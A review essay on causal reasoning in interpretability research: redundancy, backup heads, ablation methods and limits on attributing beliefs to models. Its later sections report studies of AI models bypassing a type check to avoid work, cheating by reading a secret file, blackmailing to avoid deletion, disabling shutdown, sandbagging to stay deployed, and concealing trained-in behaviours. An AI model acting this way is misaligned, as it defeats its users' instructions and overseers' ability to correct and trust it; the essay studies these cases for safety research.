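In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argued that interpretability researchers had adopted the counterfactual theory of causation without allowing for its known problems. Two of these problems are that tests of single components miss redundant causes and that counterfactual dependence isn't transitive.

Mueller illustrates the lack of transitivity with an example of Hall's. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. With 1 for yes and 0 for no:

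duck = boulder

survive = 1 − boulder × (1 − duck)

Setting "duck" to 0 while the boulder is rolling changes "survive" from 1 to 0. Setting "boulder" to 0 leaves it at 1.

If a circuit diagram has an arrow from A to B and another from B to the output, the output may still not depend on A. According to Halpern, it does depend on A if each value of B can result from some value of A and every route from A to the output passes through B. Mueller doubts that single neurons, heads or learned features often meet these conditions, because many components jointly determine B and many routes bypass it. Every route does pass through the entire residual stream at the end of a layer, but that is too coarse a unit to explain much.

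This makes it risky to discard every component that has no measurable effect on the final output. An earlier study of how the small model Pythia-70M continues numbered lists had found a feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller reran the method, measuring effects on that feature instead of on the output, and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing lists. The rerun also found a feature for numbers inside citations, which probably reflects the dataset more than counting. Keeping every local dependence would fill a diagram with such details.

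### What one-at-a-time tests miss

Mueller expects redundancy to be common in neural networks because researchers can prune them heavily without much loss of performance. If either of two neurons is enough to push a third onto a flat part of its activation curve, removing just one changes almost nothing, as with a and b in the table. *Representation in large language models*, a philosophical paper, holds that both redundant causes play a causal role, even though the outcome would be the same if one were absent. Hall would agree if "causal role" means production.

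Mueller recommends testing combinations of components, using more varied prompts, and building toy models with known backups to check the methods. Investigators should also activate components that are off, not only ablate components that are on. Doing so would find both a and the idle backup, as the row for restoring shows. But it finds any component that could produce the output, including those that played no part this time.

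Mueller also admitted that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers had found backup heads, but those are a case of preemption. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each still has a measurable effect.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

A year later, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, proposed a way to search for redundancy without testing every combination. They classify a component's incoming connections by how they work together. In Heimersheim and Nanda's small circuits, only noising found every input to an AND gate, and only denoising found every input to an OR gate. Chen and colleagues add ADDER gates, which sum their inputs and whose inputs both methods find. They therefore run both noising and denoising, and label each connection by which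 of them finds it.

This explains why repeated searches can return different circuits for the same behavior. Suppose a search removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the behavior. At an OR gate with two inputs, it discards the first input it tests, because the second is enough, and then keeps the second. A gradient-based search can miss both inputs, just as the gradient in the table misses a and b.

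Which connections belong in a circuit also depends on whether the circuit is supposed to perform the task by itself or to contain everything that must be removed to stop it. The smallest circuit that can perform the task needs only one input to each OR gate but every input to each AND gate. The smallest set of connections whose removal stops the task includes every input to each OR gate but only one input to each AND gate.

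On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, removing a single OR connection had little effect. This is weak evidence of redundancy, because a connection is labeled OR only if noising failed to find it. Chen and colleagues also compared their gates with the roles Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. OR gates almost always combined heads with the same role, while AND gates typically combined heads with different roles. This is better evidence because the roles came from earlier work. ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than OR or AND gates, as Mueller's remark about adding up suggests.

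However, the labels depend partly on the search. If noising keeps many more connections than denoising, some ADDER connections are labeled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore made the two searches return the same number of connections. One search algorithm then found the three types in nearly equal numbers, while another found far more ADDER connections.

### Redundant or merely additive?

A group of components can look redundant because the investigator recorded only whether the answer changed. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied conflicts between what an image shows and what a model already believes. In Qwen-VL 7B, the researchers ablated 21 heads that promote the answer from prior knowledge. In 85.5% of the cases where this changed the answer, ablating any single head would not have changed it. But ablating individual heads reduced the prior-based answer's logit margin by 0.2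 to 1.7, so their contributions added up. In PaliGemma 3B, the share was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found what might seem a clearer case of redundancy. Small models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate answer is "Simba" and final answer is "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question that asks only for the intermediate answer. Patching all 12 usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In Qwen3-1.7B, patching four neurons was enough to make the model prefer "Simba" on the *Lion King* question.

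Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference on 3 of the 10 questions where the full group worked in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Disturbing either subset was enough to overturn the original answer, which is closer to an AND gate than to overdetermination. If "Scar" were overdetermined, it would have two sufficient causes and would survive the loss of either one.

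A sum with a threshold explains the result better. Adding up the neurons' separate effects, with some scaling, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. When a model only slightly prefers the right answer, many different subsets can determine its answer. Non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original preference was weak and in 4 of the 13 where it was strong. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results.

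Other studies found cases closer to true redundancy. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examined a language model built from units that compute logical operations. Ablating a single unit changed the log probability of the next token by less than 0.001, but ablating a whole block did more damage than ablating its parts separately did in total. The paper explains that training spreads each feature over many units, and it recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once. Ahmad and colleagues found something similar in the three models where two core neurons carried much of the true-or-false verdict. Slightly weakening both neurons together changed downstream responses by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone, which suggests that each carries some of the signal when the other is disturbed.

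Redundancy can even occur inside one attention head. Suppose a head attends equally to two positions that supply the same information. Lowering the attention score of one moves its weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) shows that the gradient for each score nearly vanishes in this situation. For position j, it is

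sⱼ × (gⱼ − Σₖ sₖgₖ)

where sⱼ is the position's attention weight and gⱼ is how much the output changes per unit of that weight. If every position that gets any weight has the same g, the bracket is zero, even when the output depends heavily on the information they share.

None of these studies shows a large, ordinary language model in which two active components would each have produced the full outcome alone. Mueller's admission still seems right for strict overdetermination, but there is much better evidence for partial redundancy.

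Partial redundancy raises a separate problem, which *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) illustrates with a poisoning. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose, Julie gives him a full one, and he dies. If Julie could have given nothing, changing her action alone would have saved Bob, so Halpern's 2015 definition doesn't count Jane's action as even part of a cause. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Bob would have survived only if both actions had changed, so Jane's action counts as part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn finds it strange that the status of Jane's action should depend on Julie's options.

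In a network, the replacement values correspond to Julie's options. Suppose a behavior occurs whenever a + b is at least 1, with a at 0.5 and b at 1. Setting b to zero stops the behavior, so a is not needed as part of the cause. Setting b to an average value of 0.5 instead stops the behavior only if a is lowered too. The replacement value for one component can therefore determine whether another counts as part of the cause.

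### Does ablation miss the main cause or the backup?

According to Mueller's account of preemption, ablating one component at a time finds the main cause and misses the backup. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite in *Slaying the Hydra* for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. When they replaced activations without holding any others fixed, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the primary name movers 0.14.

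Both results are possible, depending on how fully the backup replaces p and whether it is already active when p is present. In the table, ablation gives p a score of 0.2 and the backup 0, as Mueller describes. If b were 1 instead of 0.8, the backup would replace p fully and ablation would give both a score of 0. A backup could also always add 0.3 to the output and add up to 0.8 more when p is missing. Removing p would then lower the output by 0.2 and removing the backup would lower it by 0.3, so ablation would rank the backup first.

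GPT-2's backup heads are active in this way, since Gong and colleagues found that they directly add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 after the primary name movers are ablated. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that noising underrates both the primary and backup heads compared with denoising. The name mover with the largest denoising effect ranks only 12th by noising, and the four backups that most resemble name movers fall from ranks 4–12 by denoising to ranks 15–128 by noising.

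Three of those four "backups" have about the same effect whether or not the primary name movers are present, so they seem to work alongside the primaries rather than substitute for them. Other heads in the group do compensate when the primaries are ablated. One head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another switched from hurting the right answer to helping it. Dyrkolbotn proposes treating a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. By that standard, finding a head after ablating the name movers isn't enough to call it a backup.

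### Ablating the backup after the main cause

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, provides some of this evidence. It ablates each candidate in the intact model, ablates it again after removing a known group of components, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. In the backup circuit, ablating b has no effect while p is present but causes a drop of 0.8 once p is removed.

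A dormant backup and a component that does nothing can provably have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based only on these can tell them apart.

On the Mary-and-John task, the ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Removing other groups of three heads did similar damage, but the figure fell to about 40%, worse than chance, so the method was not merely detecting damage.

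When the backups were held at their original outputs while the name movers were ablated, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This confirms that the backups' response was preserving the answer.

The method worked less well beyond this circuit. Across 12 tests in GPT-2 small, its ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with directly measured repair. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit beat adding random heads in all eight, but beat adding the next-strongest heads of a similar kind in only five. The method also needs a known main cause to start from. With two sufficient causes, removing cause a would reveal cause b, but a search that begins with single ablations would not single out a.

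### Averaging over witnesses

*Slaying the Hydra* handles backups by holding some later components in place. The method patches a set of components C with their values from a second prompt, while holding a set of later components W at their values from the original prompt:

effect of C given W = y − (y after do(C := C′), with W held at its actual values)

Here y is the output measure and C′ is the set of replacement values. The result is the ordinary noising effect when W is empty and the direct effect when W contains every later component. Investigators rarely know which components to hold fixed, so the method averages over many choices of C and W. On the Mary-and-John task, averaging raised the primary name movers' score from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered the backups' score from 0.74 to 0.60, reversing their ranking.

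Averaging also gives some credit for double prevention. If we hold the later component fixed half the time, p's score in the backup circuit is the average of 0.2 and 1, or 0.6, and j's is the average of 1 and 0, or 0.5. These scores depend on how often we hold that component fixed.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which developed this kind of averaging, proves that under certain conditions every actual cause in Halpern's sense gets a positive score. The proof applies to a score built from yes-or-no tests. *Slaying the Hydra* instead averages effects that can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out.

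Large models have too many sets of heads to test them all, so the researchers trained a program called JuntaLearner to find sets with large joint effects. It starts with large sets, which can catch causes that matter only together, and moves to smaller ones to separate their members. They tested it on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below are averages weighted toward small sets of heads, and higher is better.

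| Method | Behavior lost when the heads are patched | Behavior kept when all other heads are patched | Behavior lost, minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The tuned results use whichever setting scored best for each task and measure, so the untuned row is the fairer comparison. In that row, JuntaLearner barely beat patching heads one at a time. Its advantage was clearer on Llama-3.1-8B, where it beat every other attribution method on all three measures when Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues pooled the tasks. It was also faster there, taking about 15 minutes on the slowest task compared with 97 minutes for patching every head.

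None of the three untuned settings holds any witnesses, so these gains are not evidence that holding witnesses helps. Holding all the eligible witnesses lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it improved the measure that subtracts damage to other tasks but worsened the other two. By contrast, training on sets of decreasing size beat training on single heads for all three models.

Witnesses predictably helped little, because all three measures test dependence by letting the remaining components respond, and a witness removes the compensation this allows. The three name movers have the highest scores when witnesses are included, so they are the right place to start when looking for the heads that produced "Mary". Removing only those three would still be a poor way to stop GPT-2 from giving that answer.

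## How far does a result about a component support a claim about the model's reason?

Suppose a language model normally refuses to say how much of a sedative would be fatal, but gives the figure to a user who writes like a hospital doctor. An investigator finds a direction in the model's activations that seems to represent "the user is a doctor". When the investigator suppresses this direction, the model refuses such requests more often. The investigator then reports that the model answered because it believed the user was a doctor.

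The report may be right, but it combines several claims, and the experiment directly supports only the weakest of them.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Suppressing the direction changes how often the model refuses | The same prompts with and without the change |
| Suppressing it would have changed this answer | The same change on this prompt, with a decision about what else may respond |
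| The direction represents "the user is a doctor" | Prompts that separate being a doctor from whatever usually goes with it, such as medical vocabulary |
| That representation helped produce this answer | Its activity in the unaltered run, and a route from it to the output |
| The model answered because it believed the user was a doctor | Signs that the representation works like a belief, and that it led to the answer |

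Ablation and patching can show that a component affects an answer, and contribution methods can show that it helped produce one. These results don't by themselves show what the component represents, and calling that representation a belief requires further evidence. A belief normally responds to evidence and guides many different actions. If the model believed that the user was a doctor, it should also use technical terms and leave out the advice to consult a doctor, and it should stop treating the user as a doctor if the user mentions being a novelist.

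### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should state such claims in the vocabulary of causal inference. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if researchers could compute it perfectly. The intervention class is the set of changes to the model needed to estimate it. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't distinguish. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if measuring it shows which class is right, but not which hypothesis within that class.

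Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual) distinguish the questions one can ask about a model's refusals. At the level of association, one asks whether a layer's representation h predicts refusal, meaning that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). If it does, a separate classifier can use h to predict refusal. The layer may still not cause refusals, since something earlier in the network could cause both h and the refusal.

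In an intervention, one sets h to a chosen value h′ and checks whether p(refusal | do(h := h′)) differs from p(refusal). A difference shows that setting h to h′ changes the probability of refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that h is the only mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal).

At the counterfactual level, both the question and its answer apply to a single run of the model. For example, if the model complied with a harmful prompt while its activations were h₀, we can ask what change to h₀ would have made it refuse that prompt.

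Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next, but papers often word their claims as if it did. Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and a panel of seven models repeated the classification. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording stronger than the method supported, and 12.4% were two levels too strong, as when a paper trained a classifier on activations and concluded that the model "encodes" something.

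The figure depends on how literally one reads such words. It falls to 47.0% if one excuses the 12 claims that overreached only through conventional phrases, such as "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues say they measured wording and that the result is no reason to distrust the findings themselves.

### Can anyone verify a counterfactual about one case?

Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about single cases are largely unverifiable. Mueller, one of Joshi's coauthors, wrote in 2024 that counterfactuals are "easy to obtain" in neural networks, unlike in clinical trials, because researchers control the whole computation.

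Part of the disagreement is over the word "counterfactual". Mueller uses it for any activation that a component wouldn't naturally take on a prompt, so an ordinary ablation produces one. Joshi and colleagues use a stricter, three-step procedure from Pearl. One infers the outside factors behind the actual run, makes the change, and then runs the model forward with those factors held fixed. They say that patching performs only the middle step, because it lacks the structural model that the other two need. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the counterfactual question is what it would have answered if its fifth-layer activation had been the one it has for the Colosseum.

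For that example, their position seems too strong. The network is a structural causal model, and the only outside factors are the prompt and any random numbers used to pick the next word. An investigator who keeps both fixed can rerun the case with the new activation and see what the model would have done. The investigator must also specify whether other components, such as GPT-2's backup heads, may respond to the change.

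Joshi and colleagues' argument is stronger when the counterfactual involves a concept. "The model believes the user is a doctor" isn't one of the network's variables, so an investigator can't set it to false directly. They have to choose activations to stand for the belief and decide what would have stayed the same without it, such as whether the model would still have represented the medical vocabulary. Different choices can give different answers, and rerunning the network can't by itself show which choice captures the belief.

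### When several explanations fit

Someone who can read and set every neuron in a network may still be unable to determine what it computes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first searched for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They found 85, and they could interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They then started from two algorithms for XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", and searched for neurons that responded to interchange interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

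One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when neither input is true, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we raise the threshold to 1.5.

Some of the surplus comes from the tests, because a circuit may be able to compute XOR alone even though the full network also gets its answer through other neurons. Checking which steps were active in the actual run could rule some circuits out. But when Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. They also found that training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. They accept that large language models may differ from these toy networks, but they think someone would have to show why the problem would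 go away there.

In the sedative case, "the user is a doctor" and "the user writes like a doctor" are in the same equivalence class if they always occur together in the investigator's prompts. More prompts of the same kind won't separate them, but a prompt from a patient who has picked up medical jargon or a doctor who writes casually would.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

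Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report a similar result in BERT, a language model from 2018. They gave it random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) predicted this with some success. They don't expect the individual correlations to survive a correction for the number of tests. The probe probably works because even a random network gives different words different activations, so a classifier can learn to tell "wonderful" from "dull".

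The obvious control is to rerun the analysis on the same architecture with random weights. If a probe for "the user is a doctor" did nearly as well on the random network, its accuracy would mostly reflect the words in the prompt rather than anything the trained model had inferred about the user. Researchers can also randomize one block of layers or use a partly trained version of the model, though each of these controls tests something slightly different.

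Causal methods need this control too. Ablating part of a random network does change its output, but it would be false to conclude that the part detects sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the excess of explanations from causal methods to overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions. For probes, it attributes the problem to underspecification, in which many different explanations fit the same data, and recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation. The diagnosis for causal methods may be overstated, since nobody has clearly shown strict overdetermination in a large language model.

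A probe that does far better on the trained network than on an untrained one has detected something the network learned in training. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Testing an explanation's predictions is also a way to judge it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a pipeline that does this for unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model flags anything odd. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each flagged behavior, editing the prompt, sampling again and measuring how often the behavior occurs. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

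In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names seem to have caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools that read activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in a sentence or two, and a sparse autoencoder lists the learned features that are active. A predictor agent saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. Some predictors could also call one of the tools up to five times.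 To keep the labels clear, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
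| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting each tool's prompts and settings but couldn't produce a gain.

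The predictors used the tools, but in one case the autoencoder misled a predictor. Gemma had called a Twitch tool with the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had leaned toward the right answer.

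The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever the connection between them. The autoencoder's output described one as causing the other for 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Looser hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could get from the transcript. We would expect this from the ladder, because the tools show what is active, which is evidence of association, while the predictor had to forecast the result of an intervention.

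Karvonen and colleagues note several limits to the result. Anyone who can sample from the model could simply run the edit, so the test is a stand-in for cases that nobody can check. All the behaviors had causes that an edit to the prompt could expose, and most were fairly simple; more sophisticated behavior might have clearer internal representations. Nobody knows the best achievable score, because some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them. The activations might also contain the connection in a form that better tools could extract.

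CHIVE also excluded steering and patching, because altering the activations would come close to running the experiment. Its results therefore count against inferring a cause from a description of what was active, but they give no reason to doubt ablation or patching.

Defenders of these tools often say their real value is in suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behavior and described only the behavior to two older Claude models. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

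Asking the model doesn't seem to give special access to its reasons either. Training Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on CHIVE's experiments made them much better at predicting how edits would change their own behavior, and brought their performance close to that of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about both themselves and each other, neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model did.

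### Finding a hidden behavior

Internal tools have done better at a different task, finding behaviors that a model hides. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to admit it. An investigator agent questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behavior was right.

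With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box, meaning that they used only the model's text. In each, a second model wrote many varied prompts for a particular trick:

- continuing raw text with no chat format (58.0%)
- writing the user's next message instead of the assistant's (53.2%)
- continuing a reply whose opening words the tool had supplied (51.6%)

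The five tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models in which the researchers had implanted the behavior through documents describing it and used the milder training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned the behavior from example conversations. Steering the models toward honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

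Karvonen and colleagues suggest why such tools can work on implanted behaviors and fail on natural ones. Narrow training leaves traces of content that the prompt doesn't explain. If a model has been trained to conceal a secret word, that word may be active even when the prompt doesn't mention it, and an investigator can look for this anomaly. When a model misreads a function because of its parameter names, the names are already in the prompt, so there is no such anomaly to find. AuditBench also tests only whether an investigator can identify what a model tends to do. An investigator could correctly identify a secret loyalty without knowing whether it caused any particular answer.

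### What "because it believed" adds

People who investigate real incidents often report what a model believed or considered acceptable without explicitly saying that this caused its action. In a post accompanying the CHIVE paper, Karvonen and colleagues point out that these claims usually imply a counterfactual. One of their examples is the claim that a model thought it was legitimate to bypass permissions. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought this was illegitimate.

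A model's belief can be real, and can even lead to its action, when the model would have acted the same way without it. Suzy's throw broke a bottle that would have broken anyway. Similarly, the model may have told the user the fatal dose because it believed the user was a doctor, even though the user's mention of a safety course would have been enough without that belief. Someone worried that the model would tell a teenager the same thing needs to know whether the answer depended on the belief.

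The timing of a reading also matters, because investigators often take readings after the model has acted, and a representation of having deceived someone could be very different from an intention to deceive.

For these reasons, Karvonen and colleagues treat causal claims based on such readings as suggestive only, and would ideally check them by altering the prompt or the activations. They admit that isolating the suspected cause is often hard. Deleting "I'm an anesthetist" from the sedative prompt removes a medical word as well as a fact about the user. Changing it to "My sister is an anesthetist" keeps the word but removes the fact. If the model then refuses, the investigator can patch the supposed doctor direction from the original prompt into the edited one. If that restores the answer, while patching in directions for tone or vocabulary doesn't, there is good evidence that the response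 depended on the model's representation of the user.

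## What have investigators asked about a model's reasons, and what did they find?

When a company catches a model doing something harmful, it urgently needs to know why the model did it. Suppose a coding agent deletes the code that monitors it. The agent may have been trying to make the program faster without realizing what the code was for. If so, a filter that makes it ask a person before deleting anything would probably be enough. But if the agent was trying to escape oversight, it would look for a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive precautions.

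In 2026 some researchers began to call this kind of inquiry model forensics. The investigator starts from something a model has already done and tries to find out why, whether or not the answer incriminates the model. The researchers borrow a distinction from Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who class a harmful action as misalignment if the model knew it was going against what the user wanted, and as a mistake if the model didn't realize it was causing harm.

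*Model Incrimination* (2026) follows a protocol with two steps. The investigator first reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, for ideas about what caused the action. The investigator then tests those ideas, mainly by changing the prompt or the files and tools around the model and running it again. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of what drove a model, which is why the second step is necessary. Nobody knows the true motive in these cases, so the paper relies on independent experiments that point to the same answer. (Models with implanted behaviors, like those of Sheshadri and colleagues, could offer a way to check the protocol itself.)

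### An agent that avoids work

One of the paper's six test environments gives a programming task to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI. The model has to add an automatic check for type errors (places where code uses the wrong kind of data) to a software library, then save a small file to the project. The library already has a great many type errors, so the check blocks the file. The model can either fix them all or violate its instructions by getting around the check. It got around the check in 13% of runs, and in its reasoning it often mentioned how much work the errors would be to fix.

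If the model was avoiding effort, it should use workarounds less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The investigators reduced the number of errors while keeping the instructions the same, and the rate of workarounds fell smoothly. They also considered whether the model had mistakenly thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone. When they described the situation in the third person and asked what to do, the model never recommended leaving them.

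The investigators next asked whether Kimi knew the user would disapprove. If it did, it might try to hide what it had done. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, where a narrow review would miss the workaround and a broad one would catch it. Kimi didn't choose the narrow review more often after a workaround than after honest work. The investigators concluded that Kimi does tend to avoid effort, but found no substantial evidence that it knew it was acting against the user's wishes. They caution that this result doesn't rule out that it knew, since Kimi may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover them up.

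Another result for the same model weakens the evidence from the third-person question. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz had Kimi K2 Thinking find a secret number using a program that gave wrong hints 30% of the time. In 76.8% of runs, it cheated by reading the number from a file. When they asked the model afterward about its own conduct, it called this a legitimate solution about 80% of the time, but it never did so when they asked about the same conduct in the third person. So what Kimi says someone should do can be a poor guide to what it considers allowed while working. During the programming job, it might have thought it could leave the errors alone.

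### Blackmail and shutdown

Some misbehavior that looks like self-preservation depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In one test, models blackmailed people who were threatening to delete them. The prompt told the models to think about what their circumstances meant for their goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

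The instruction made a large difference, but this doesn't rule out self-preservation. Telling a model to consider whether it can go on pursuing its goals might make it concerned about its own deletion, and that concern might lead it to blackmail. Macar and colleagues tested this possibility in *Thought Branches* (2025) by having models rewrite individual sentences of their reasoning. Sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate, which is evidence against this explanation, at least when the model writes its concern down.

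Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why models working on math problems disabled a shutdown mechanism even though they had instructions to allow shutdown. The models also had instructions to complete the problems. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction to follow.

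This comparison is between an unresolved conflict in the instructions and a resolved one. A model with a weak preference for staying on might act on it only when its instructions leave room for that. The result is therefore better evidence that the model has no drive to stay on strong enough to override a clear order than that it has no such drive at all.

### Was the model confused, or did it want to be deployed?

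The same difficulty led to an open dispute over sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Singh and Kroiz adapted a test in which a model finds a document before answering arithmetic questions. According to the document, if the model scores above 50%, the developers will remove its knowledge of arithmetic instead of deploying it. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 sandbagged in 60.5% of runs. When the document instead applied the same consequences to scores below 50%, R1 scored too low in only about 1% of runs.

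R1's reasoning suggested an innocent explanation, since the model often seemed unsure whether the developers wanted it to fail. Singh and Kroiz therefore made two sets of edits that were meant to clear up this confusion without ordering the model to do its best:

- They removed a sentence saying that the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, marked the consequences as a note for developers, and made the document longer.
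- They moved the consequences to a log of past changes, with a comment that the policy still applied but the model wasn't meant to see it.

The edits reduced sandbagging to 4.2% in R1 and from 31.6% to zero in OpenAI's o3. Singh and Kroiz concluded that confusion explained nearly all of the sandbagging in both models, although they were less confident about o3 because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

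Bronson Schoen disagreed that o3 was simply confused about what people wanted. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), which he had worked on, found that o3 sandbagged when a high score would lead to it not being deployed or losing abilities, but not when a high score had various other consequences. Schoen argued that if o3 were confused, it should have been confused in those cases too.

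The investigators replied that the prompt had begun by mentioning deployment, so only a consequence about deployment would clash with that opening and make failure look like what the developers wanted. Schoen then produced results from prompts without the opening. With many of these prompts, o3 still sandbagged when deployment or its abilities were at stake, and it almost never did so for the other consequences. The investigators accepted that this answered their objection and said they had worded their conclusion about o3 too strongly.

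The investigators and Schoen continued to disagree about what the edits showed. The investigators pointed out that they had designed the edits for R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, so they hadn't kept trying edits until o3's misbehavior went away. Schoen suspected that some combination of edits can almost always make misbehavior disappear, which would let people dismiss real misalignment as confusion.

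Both sets of results can be right. Suppose o3 sandbags only if it prefers to be deployed and its instructions leave room to think that failing is acceptable. Clarifying the instructions would then end the sandbagging, even though the preference was also a cause. Ambiguity would explain why o3 sandbagged with one version of the document rather than another, and the preference would explain why it sandbagged to avoid losing deployment rather than to avoid other consequences. Schoen's results are good evidence that confusion isn't the whole explanation for o3. The case for confusion is stronger for R1, whose reasoning expresses it openly, but Singh and Kroiz hadn't varied the consequences for R1 in the same way.

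### Why did Kimi warn the investors?

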